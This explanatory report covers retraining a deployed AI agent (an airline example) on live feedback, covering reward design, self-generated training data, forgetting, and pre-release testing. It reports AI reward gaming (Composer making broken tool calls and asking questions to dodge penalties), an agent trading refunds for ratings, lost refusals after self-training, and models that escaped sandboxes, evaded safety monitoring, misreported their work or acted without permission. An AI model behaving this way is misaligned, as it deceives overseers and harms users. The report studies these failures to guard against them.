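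In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These effects are modest. The first two measures also probably resemble the training rewards, so they are better evidence that training raised Composer's reward than that it improved the code. For example, a bad edit can stay in the code because nobody notices it.

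Composer also learned to game its rewards by deliberately making broken tool calls when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer avoided the negative reward for failing. Broken calls received no positive reward either, but training made failed valid attempts less likely, which shifted probability to other outputs, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

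The other case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. It couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and nothing in the reward pushed it back towards editing. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. Cursor Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which scores 0. That option is deliberate, because silence is often right for a tool that interrupts people, though it is usually wrong for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

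Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users who want something done will object, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is partly right, but it depends on the users noticing and on the reward reflecting their objections. Monitoring caught the clarifying questions, which had got past both the users and the reward. Similarly, an airline that penalised wrong booking changes could end up with an agent that asks one more question or passes the customer to human staff. The airline should therefore track how often the agent does either, as well as its reward.

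### Successful and corrected attempts

Training on attempts that passed a verifier is safer than training on attempts that pleased a customer. But the verifier checks only the result, so an agent that skipped the fare lookup and happened to be right also passes. Supervised fine-tuning on that conversation reinforces skipping the lookup, the habit the airline wants to remove. The airline should keep only the successful attempts where the agent looked up the fare before acting.

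Successes also come mostly from easy tasks. If the agent handles 900 easy conversations and 100 hard ones, and succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, the training set contains 810 easy conversations and 10 hard ones. Hard conversations fall from 10% of the traffic to 1.2% of the training set, and they probably include the tasks where the capability gap lies. The airline can limit this imbalance by choosing a fixed number of examples for each type of request, provided that the agent sometimes succeeds at each type.

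Correcting failures also produces examples of hard tasks. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the agent got a hint and a second try after a rejected attempt. If the second try succeeded, it became a new example. It was also paired with the failed attempt, so that training could raise the probability of the successful attempt relative to the failed one. Dong and colleagues' method of resuming from just before the first mistake serves the same purpose.

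A corrected example can mislead if the hint supplied something the agent should have looked up. Suppose the hint tells the agent that the ticket is basic economy, and the agent refuses the change. With the hint removed, the example shows an agent refusing without looking anything up. A model trained on many such examples might refuse passengers who are entitled to a change. A better hint would tell the agent to look up the fare, so the lookup appears in the example.

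### SEAL and training text the model writes for itself

A model can also write its own training material. In SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train a model to do this well. To teach it the contents of a passage, the system goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of implications, called a "self-edit".
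2. The system trains a temporary adapter on the passage and this text.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system repeats this for five self-edits per passage and keeps the one whose adapted model scores highest.
5. It fine-tunes the original model on the winning self-edits, so that it writes more like them in future.

The reward is thus the improvement in the trained copy, not how good the text looks. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, after learning either one passage or 200 passages together:

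| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. Adding implications written by the untrained model raised the score by about six points for a single passage, and training the model to write better ones added seven more. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is only 0.7 points on single passages, about seven of the 974 questions, but it is more convincing with 200 passages.

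Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC, an older benchmark related to the games in ARC-AGI-3. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose from a menu of ways to make more examples from the puzzle's own, such as rotating and flipping them, rather than writing text. It also set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time (29 of 40 attempts), compared with 20% (8 of 40) before it had learned to choose and 0% with no weight update. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. Zweiger and colleagues also picked puzzles that a good human-designed configuration could solve, which is why that configuration scored 100%. The result shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but it is weak evidence about ARC puzzles in general.

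The method takes a lot of computation because each reward requires a training run. Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round uses 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. These 750 runs take about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. Each passage also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too, but it might then write questions that its self-edits happen to answer.

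Repeated edits interfere with each other. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn eight passages in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran SEAL's procedure on 100 passages in sequence. At the end, the model answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% for the same model without any training.

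The paper's own system, SCoL, has the model choose which of its layers to update, and its reward subtracts any loss on earlier passages. It answered 35.4% of the questions correctly immediately after learning each passage and 20.5% at the end. The final score is far better than SEAL's but lower than the model's score before any training. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1% at the end, which suggests that the learned choice of layers contributed little to retention, although it did improve immediate accuracy.

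SEAL's researchers wrote the instruction that tells the model what kind of text to produce. Another successor, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), let the model write this instruction itself. The best result with model-written instructions was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction, which simply asks for several rewrites of the passage. The model's instructions also quickly became similar to one another. Showing the model a record of its best and worst past instructions improved the scores but could make the instructions converge faster.

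In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each generated text contributed to the trained model's final score, so a single training run is enough to reward many texts individually. The score must change smoothly with the model's weights, so the method can't use a pass-or-fail result such as "the passenger was correctly refused".

In one experiment, a generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and a small model trained on the paraphrases ended up with the pattern of a QR code in its weights. An operator therefore can't rely only on reading the training text to check what it will teach, and also has to test the model trained on it.

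SEAL's results on passages concern learning facts, but the airline's agent needs to learn a habit, so the training material it writes for itself would have to be practice tasks.

### Answers from a stronger teacher

A stronger model can write the demonstrations instead, but its answers may be wrong, or right but hard for the student to learn from. SEAL's results may reflect the second problem. Training on GPT-4.1's text worked better than training on text from the small model before its SEAL training when there was a single passage, but slightly worse when there were 200.

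One remedy is to reward the teacher for solutions that the student can easily follow. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a method that scores a worked solution on whether it is correct and on how likely each step is under the student model. The reward is the product of the two scores, so it is low for a correct solution that the student would be very unlikely to produce and zero for any wrong solution.

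The teacher and student in this method both start as Qwen3-1.7B, but the teacher also gets privileged information such as the reference solution. The airline could do the same by giving a copy of its agent the auditor's verdict and having it write the conversation that should have happened.

*Optimsyn* (2026) ties the reward more directly to the student's benefit. A model writes the criteria for a good question and answer, a teacher writes the pair, and the reward for the criteria depends on how much training on the pair is estimated to help the student.

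The teacher can still make mistakes. Kongsilp used Qwen3-32B to label users' reactions for the second version of the judge, and on two datasets Qwen3-32B's labels matched the data's own indication of success 81% and 85% of the time. A stronger teacher may also apply airlines' usual treatment of basic economy tickets instead of this airline's rules. The operator should run the teacher's answers through the same verifier as all other answers.

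### Practice that the model can repeat

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier and many attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calls the second requirement "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. His example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs. Checking whether the agent ordered the right item is easy, but a thousand agents can't rehearse the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. For coding, a laboratory can give each of a thousand agents an identical copy of the software. Patel thinks this difference is an underrated reason why progress on computer use has been slower. He also cites a shortage of good training data and the amount of context that video uses.

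Cursor gets around the requirement by averaging over hundreds of millions of requests a day, which removes much of the noise even though no programmer sees the same suggestion eight times. Jackson and colleagues still need large batches to see progress, and Cursor collects billions of tokens for each new version of Composer. At 2,000 conversations a day and, say, 5,000 tokens each, the airline would need 100 days to collect its first billion, so an ordinary business will usually need simulated practice.

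A laboratory can build copies of common applications, but Patel describes this as laborious at present and expects faster progress once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves. Automated methods have since made some progress with simpler environments, such as *TRACE*'s practice environments for customer service. *SENTINEL* (2026) also generates tasks aimed at the agent's observed failures. It identifies verifiability as a key difficulty, since a language model that invents both a task and its solution may get either wrong. Several recent methods avoid this by starting from actions that have worked. For the airline, a program could cancel an eligible booking in a copy of the system and then write the request that should lead to that cancellation. The task is then certain to be possible, and the correct final state is known.

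The agent must attempt a generated task many times to establish that it is neither too easy nor too hard. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains models to write tasks in mathematics, code puzzles and software repair, and looks for a way to estimate their difficulty during training with less computation.

Some evidence suggests that generated practice can partly replace real tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on real programming problems plus 20,000 synthetic ones could beat training on a larger set of 81,000 real problems. But this work covers code, mathematics and tool calls, where the environment is itself a program. It doesn't test Patel's prediction about accurate copies of complex applications. Such copies also wouldn't help with his harder examples, such as building a business or winning an election, where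 the outcome takes months and nobody can replay it.

### Errors that training amplifies

A verifier that rarely accepts wrong work can still produce a bad training set. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of wrong attempts among the lessons is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $f$ at 3%, about 3% of the training examples are wrong for an agent that succeeds half the time, and 36% are wrong for an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time. The examples are therefore least reliable for the worst gaps, which an operator most wants to fix. Kongsilp aimed for an $f$ of 3% with the second version of the judge. On booking and ordering tasks, $f$ was 8.1% when the judge hadn't been trained on that type of task. At that rate, 61% of the training examples would be wrong for the agent that succeeds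 5% of the time.

A model trained on failures fails more often, so the verifier has more failures to accept the next night. Across 97 of Kongsilp's two-week runs, a higher share of failures among the training examples strongly predicted a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81). Training on failures may not be the whole cause, since a weak model also produces more failures to begin with, but the runs that collapsed after one night suggest that it caused much of the decline. Before each training run, the airline can check a random sample of accepted attempts by hand, paying most attention to the requests that its agent handles worst.

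Using the model as its own verifier is riskier. In *TTSR* (2026), a model writes variants of questions it has failed, aiming for ones it gets right about half the time, and treats its own most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often. In Kongsilp's experiments, models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse, both over two weeks and over a year. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses a safer method for mathematics. The model writes simpler versions of problems it can't yet solve, but a program that checks formal proofs decides whether its solutions are correct.

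Training a model on its own output reduces variety, even with a perfect verifier. Each round favours what the model already does often and easily, so rare behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose conversations about partner airlines' tickets are 20% less common in each new batch of self-generated examples than in the data the model last trained on. After ten rounds, their share has fallen to about 11% of what it was (0.8¹⁰).

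Mixing in real data can stop this fall. If a fraction $\alpha$ of every training set is real and each round otherwise keeps a fraction $s$ of the rare cases, their share settles at

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)s}$$

of the original level. With $s$ at 0.8, making 20% of the data real keeps 56% of the original share, and making half of it real keeps 83%. Another option is to keep all the old data and add each new batch to it. Starting with one batch of real data and adding batches of equal size, the airline would still have 66% of the original share after ten rounds, though it would keep falling slowly. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) adds to its data in this way, and rewards new text for staying faithful to the human-written source.

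This simplified calculation shows that the protection depends on including real data, or the full original set, in every round. The real data must contain the rare cases, so a small random sample may not be enough. It also mustn't go through the filter that removes those cases from the synthetic data. The airline's own records only partly qualify, because its agent wrote half of every conversation. The passengers' requests are real, but the airline still needs its staff or a reliable verifier to supply the right responses.

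## Updating the weights without losing skills or safety behaviour

Training that teaches the airline's agent to check fare conditions before it changes a booking may also make it worse at tracing lost luggage, or less likely to refuse a caller who wants another passenger's address. This kind of forgetting has been known since at least 1989, when research showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite earlier learning, as *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts. Recent experiments have found different amounts of forgetting in language models, but they also show that an operator can prevent much of it.

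### Why training on one thing damages another

Forgetting happens mainly because a model uses the same weights for many tasks and the loss, the number that training is meant to lower, usually measures performance only on the new task.

A model with just two weights is enough to show this. It gives each request a refusal score, where 1 means refuse and 0 means allow:

$$\text{score} = w_c\,c + w_b\,b$$

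Here $c$ is 1 if the passenger wants to change a flight, and $b$ is 1 if the ticket is basic economy. Both weights start at 0.5. A request to change a basic economy ticket scores 1, which is correct, but a request to change a flexible ticket scores 0.5 when it should score 0. The airline trains the model on flexible tickets only, so the loss is $w_c^2$. Training lowers $w_c$ to 0 but does not change $w_b$, because $b$ is 0 in every example. Requests to change basic economy tickets now score 0.5, and the model no longer clearly refuses them.

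Weights of $w_c = 0$ and $w_b = 1$ would get both cases right, so the two rules don't conflict. The model forgot the old rule only because the loss left out the old case. Training on a loss that included both cases, such as $w_c^2 + (w_c + w_b - 1)^2$, would have found these weights.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, in that order. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated itself, it forgot nothing.

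When a model has little room left to store information, learning one skill can weaken another. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens of text, and it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on much less text improved its Spanish without this loss. Small models trained for a very long time appeal to an airline because they are cheap to run, but they may be the hardest to update. The evidence on model size is mixed. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites research in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights, whereas Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less.

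### Mixing in old material

The most direct remedy is replay, which means including old material in the new training set. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) measures how much of a model's existing skill this can preserve. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, then tested the model's knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions.

| Training | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
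|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to a broad set of instructions. Replacing 30% of the documents with them prevented 34 points of the drop in instruction-following but lowered the knowledge score by seven points. No mixture fully preserved the original instruction-following score.

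No single share of old material in the training mix is best for every skill. *TiC-LM* (2025) compared several shares, and the mix that did best on older programming questions did worst on older mathematics questions. An airline retraining its model would therefore have to test a few shares.

Replay also requires old training text, which a company that downloads an open model usually can't get. Marek and colleagues had the model generate the text instead. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, and it wrote passages resembling its original training data. These passages worked as well as substitute text from another model's training set, and in one respect better, as the next method shows.

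### Penalising changes in the model's answers

Ordinary replay trains the model to reproduce old text. An operator can instead penalise the model for answering old material differently from before. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

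Here $x$ is a piece of old material, $y$ a possible next token, $\pi_0$ the earlier model, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. If the new model refuses it 85% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01. If it refuses only 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.23, over 20 times as much. The penalty therefore discourages large shifts much more strongly than small ones.

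Marek and colleagues tested this while teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on science and general-knowledge questions, whether the text was self-generated or a substitute. Ordinary replay of the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn another company's data on top of the Verilog.

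Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, which should have left it unchanged, but the model's instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. Sampling noise may be the cause. A sampled answer contains only one of the many tokens the model might have chosen at each point, so a small batch pushes the weights in a slightly random direction. The KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, which avoids most of this noise.

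The penalty takes more computing. In most of Marek and colleagues' experiments, each batch of new text came with a batch of old text, so the model processed about twice as much text, and the earlier model had to process the old batch too. The penalty also preserves the earlier model's faults, so the airline should apply it to conversations about luggage, refunds and privacy, but not to the fare conversations in which it wants the agent to change.

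### The model's own attempts and smaller steps

The source of the new examples can also affect how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning and trying dozens of settings. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on other tests stayed nearly the same. The supervised models reached similar new-task scores but lost much more of what they could do before.

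Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Training on examples written by someone else can move the model further from that behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting well, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor.

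A simpler method that trained only on the current model's correct attempts did about as well as GRPO, so learning from failures wasn't what protected the GRPO models. The airline could get the same benefit by training on its agent's own successful conversations, collected again as the agent changes, instead of on a stronger model's answers.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause more forgetting. They attribute much of the forgetting to researchers often choosing the training settings that score highest on the new task. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points more of the model's other abilities.

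They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, the method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed for learning new skills without forgetting old ones. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a worked example and guides the same model, which doesn't see it, as it writes its own answer. These are the results when Joshi and colleagues chose settings for the new skill and the old abilities together:

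| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, self-distillation | Loss elsewhere, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are about equal on the first two tasks, and self-distillation is clearly better on the third. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which is useful to an operator who can do only a few trial runs. But *Denser neq Better* tested another form of self-distillation and found that it didn't prevent forgetting and could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

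Poor settings probably don't explain the whole disagreement, because *RL's Razor* also compared the best results from many settings, though it used a smaller model. The two findings may be compatible, because a lower learning rate probably keeps the model's answers closer to the original model's, which *RL's Razor* says is what matters. For the airline, lowering the learning rate is the easiest remedy to try first. Joshi and colleagues' search method needed four trial runs per task instead of 21, and found equally good settings on two of the three tasks.

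### Distilling from the earlier model

An operator can also let the model forget and then restore what it lost. This is how Thinking Machines raised instruction-following from 79% to 83% in the last row of its table. The updated model answers a broad set of instructions, and the model from before the update acts as teacher. It doesn't write anything. It only calculates how probable it finds each token of the student's answer, and the token's credit is

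$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the answer so far. This works like the credit in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, except that the comparison is with the earlier model. Training stops pushing once the two models agree.

The method needs no verifier, and the teacher needs only one pass over each answer. It also preserved the new knowledge, and the knowledge score rose by five points. This is probably because the instructions were unrelated to the company's documents, so the teacher could not undo what the model had learned from them. The airline would also have to leave out fare questions, because the old agent would teach the new one to skip the check again.

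Commercial developers face a similar problem when they train a model in several stages. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's developers had to stop later stages of reinforcement learning from erasing what the model learned in earlier ones.

### Changing fewer weights

Other remedies limit which weights training can change. The most common is an adapter, such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. The model can still forget, because the adapter changes its answers whenever it is active. Thinking Machines found that a model trained with LoRA learned less from the documents and still lost instruction-following. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than those trained with full fine-tuning.

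Removing an adapter always restores the original model. Using separate adapters also protects skills learned later. If the airline trains one adapter for fare checks and another for refunds, training the second can't alter the first. But separate adapters take more storage, and twelve of the size used in *TRACE* would add about 64% to the number of stored weights. The system also has to choose between adapters, a problem *TRACE* solved with gates for four gaps. If it chose the wrong one, the customer would see the same failure as if the model had forgotten the skill.

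*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) instead protects the most influential part of each weight table. Its method, Subspace Tuning, splits each table into separate directions, ranks them by strength, and blocks training from changing the top 99%. It matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks, and models with 8 billion weights or more stayed within about 1% of their original performance on prior abilities.

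Sparse memory fine-tuning is more selective still. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots. The model reads only a few of these slots for each token. When it learns a fact, the method scores every slot by

$$\frac{\text{uses of the slot in this batch}}{\text{uses of all slots in this batch}} \times \log\frac{|B| + 1}{n + 1}$$

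where $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and $n$ is how many of them use the slot. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores 0, because log(1,001/1,001) is 0. Training updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which are busy with the new fact and rarely needed for anything else.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. Training on one fact at a time causes unusually large losses with full fine-tuning and LoRA, which normally use varied batches, so the airline shouldn't expect an 89% drop from a well-mixed training set.

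The method also requires memory layers, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting. Both experiments taught facts, but a habit such as checking the fare before acting affects many kinds of conversation and may not fit into a few hundred memory slots.

### One update after another

So far the airline has retrained its agent once. If it retrains every month, it can either update last month's model or retrain the original model on all the examples it has gathered. Suppose each round adds 1,000 new examples.

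| Method | Examples in round 12 | Total over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Update the latest model on new examples | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Update the latest model on half new, half old | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| Retrain the original on all examples | 12,000 | 78,000 |

Over $K$ rounds with $n$ new examples each, the first method trains on $nK$ examples in total and the last on $nK(K+1)/2$. Replaying a fixed number of old examples each round keeps the amount of training per round constant, but each old example appears less often as more accumulate.

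*In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares the three methods over six updates, each teaching a model a new set of sentences. After five more updates without replay, the model kept only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first round. It kept 84.8% when half of each training set came from earlier rounds. Averaged over all six sets, recall at the end was 12.6% without replay and 31.0% with it. With replay, the model recalled only about half as much as it did when trained on all six sets at once, which implies a recall of roughly 62% for joint training. Each old sentence appeared about 12 times in the second round's training set, but only about twice in the sixth.

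If the rate of loss were constant, these results would mean that the model forgot about 28% of what it still retained from the first set with each update, or 3% with replay. After 12 monthly rounds it would keep 3% of the first month's lessons, or 70% with replay. The 70% figure is probably too optimistic, since the replay gets thinner every month.

Other chains of updates have gone better, but most were shorter. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and bar exam questions in turn, without replay. With suitable settings, it learned each task without catastrophic loss of the earlier ones. *Towards Continual Learning* reports that skills also stayed at the same level through chains of two and three stages, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged the earlier skills at each stage. The longer chains in the previous section (SEAL's 100 edits and Kongsilp's simulated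 year of self-judged training) did worse.

Newly learned skills can be especially easy to lose. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) taught a model a short procedure for multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The original model solved 0.2% of the problems within the length limit, and the best of three trained versions solved 66.3%. A further round of instruction training, designed as a stress test, then eliminated the skill in all three.

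Retraining from the original model each round avoids these problems because the model learns all the lessons together. The airline can also delete outdated examples before retraining if the fare rules change, and a bad round in March doesn't affect the model it trains in April. The main drawback is repeated work. With reinforcement learning, the agent would have to practise for every gap again each month, so separate adapters may take less compute. A sensible compromise is to update the latest model with replay for a few rounds and then start again from the original.

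Retraining a model from scratch just to update its general knowledge is impractical. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to relearning how to drive in order to learn parallel parking. Developers usually continue training the existing model on newer text instead. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that this does little damage. They trained six models on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Every model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and five of the six improved on questions about older events.

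This was partly natural replay, since some 60–70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier collections and the models saw much of the old material again. The airline's new conversations may overlap less with what its agent already knows. The experiment also covered only one update, and stable averages hid some losses. On true-or-false questions about older events, one model got 26.0% newly right but 9.3% newly wrong.

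### Losing refusals

Models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, so later training can undo this. Research from 2023 found that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new examples were harmless. In 2025, researchers found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in areas unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether agents that improve themselves become less safe even without deliberately chosen bad examples like the insecure code. Models that had invented coding or planning tasks and trained on them all scored worse on safety tests afterwards, and tests during 200 steps of training showed a gradual decline. After training on its own failures, a separate agent for operating computers carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused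 and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Several of the models trained on coding tasks were base models, which haven't had the usual training as assistants, so the results may not carry over to a commercial assistant. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a comparison group on tasks that people had chosen, so self-generated tasks may be no worse for safety than other training of the same length.

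A short round of safety training at the end raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

An agent can lose safety behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. One agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from three rounds of software repair and kept them in its memory. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but with these notes in its context it refused only 54.4%. Instructing it to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

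Scaffold changes also weakened safety behaviour. An automatic search for a better coding scaffold produced one that made three attempts and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer can be the most harmful. Agents that could add tools from the internet also rarely detected malicious code hidden in them. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the malicious tools, and 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

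One of their simulations closely resembles the airline's situation. A customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and their ratings behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Its rate of unsafe answers had jumped by round 60.

The general remedies for forgetting should also help preserve refusals, but there is less evidence for this. Joshi and colleagues included refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) among their nine old abilities, and the average loss was small with good settings. But a small average loss can include a serious loss on one or two tests. After supervised training on science questions, the average fell by 1.4 points. If the whole loss had fallen equally on the two safety tests, each would have dropped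 by 6.3 points. This is a realistic concern because most of the forgetting in their experiments occurred on tests where the model writes out its answer, as it does in both safety tests.

The airline should therefore set a separate limit on lost refusals when it chooses its training settings. Its replay material can also include requests that the agent must refuse, and the airline can apply the KL penalty or distillation from the earlier model to those requests. Thinking Machines' results make distillation look promising for this, although the company measured instruction-following rather than refusals.

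### When only a few skills are added

Some practitioners reply that forgetting is a minor problem for an operator who only wants to add a few related skills for a particular job. The evidence largely supports them when the number of updates is small. Joshi and colleagues added three skills in a row with a suitable learning rate, and *TRACE* combined four adapters for customer service and still made large gains on its target benchmark. An airline that carefully retrains its agent three or four times a year will probably keep most of the agent's earlier abilities.

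The reply is weaker for an operator that retrains every month, because small losses add up. It also assumes that related skills are safer to add, which isn't always true. *In-Cell Learning* used six sets of similar sentences, and without replay each update still erased much of what the model had learned before. Related skills may rely on the same weights, as the rules for basic economy and flexible tickets did in the two-weight example.

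Training on a few related skills can also make a model worse at something unrelated. Shao and colleagues tested models that had been trained only on coding or planning, and found that they had become less safe on general tests. An operator could easily miss such a loss if it checked only the skills it added or the requests it sees every day. For example, an airline might not notice that its agent had started giving out strangers' addresses, because passengers hardly ever ask for them.

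## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a retrained model

The airline now has a candidate model that checks fare conditions more often than the current one. Retraining may also have introduced a fault that nobody has noticed, which the airline needs to find before it releases the model.

### The tests in order

Running the quickest tests first saves time, because a candidate that fails them doesn't need the rest. The practice environment can generate new tasks aimed at the fare gap, with random seeds that didn't appear in training. If the candidate still changes bookings without checking the conditions, the training didn't work.

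The candidate may score well only because it has learned patterns in the environment's generated tasks. If every generated passenger mentions the fare class in the first message, the candidate may never have learned to look it up. The airline should therefore test it next on new tasks of the same kind from a different source, such as last month's real requests with a simulated customer in place of the passenger. The airline should count wrongful refusals as well as forbidden changes.

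Tests of unrelated abilities come next, such as tracing luggage and issuing refunds, each with its own limit.

Safety tests should go beyond the situations the agent practised, because flawed practice can change behaviour far from the practice tasks. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off system it was supposed to stay in), attacked other organisations' simulated systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave to the same degree.

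OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests of this kind. Its head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. For the airline, the equivalent failures would be telling a passenger that a flight has been cancelled when it hasn't, and acting without the customer's "yes". Better fare checking shouldn't justify releasing an agent that does either.

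Cost and response time also need limits, because an agent that has learned to look things up may do it too often. If each of the airline's 2,000 daily conversations costs five cents more, the extra $100 a day cancels the whole benefit of closing the gap.

A candidate that passes should then handle a small share of real conversations, say 5%, while the old version handles the rest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The airline should likewise turn each failure in its limited release into a permanent test.

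### Keeping the old version ready

The old version keeps running during the limited release, so the airline can send all traffic back to it within minutes. The airline should decide in advance what would make it do so. One confirmed disclosure of another passenger's address might be enough, whereas poor handling of refunds over one afternoon might only call for a closer look.

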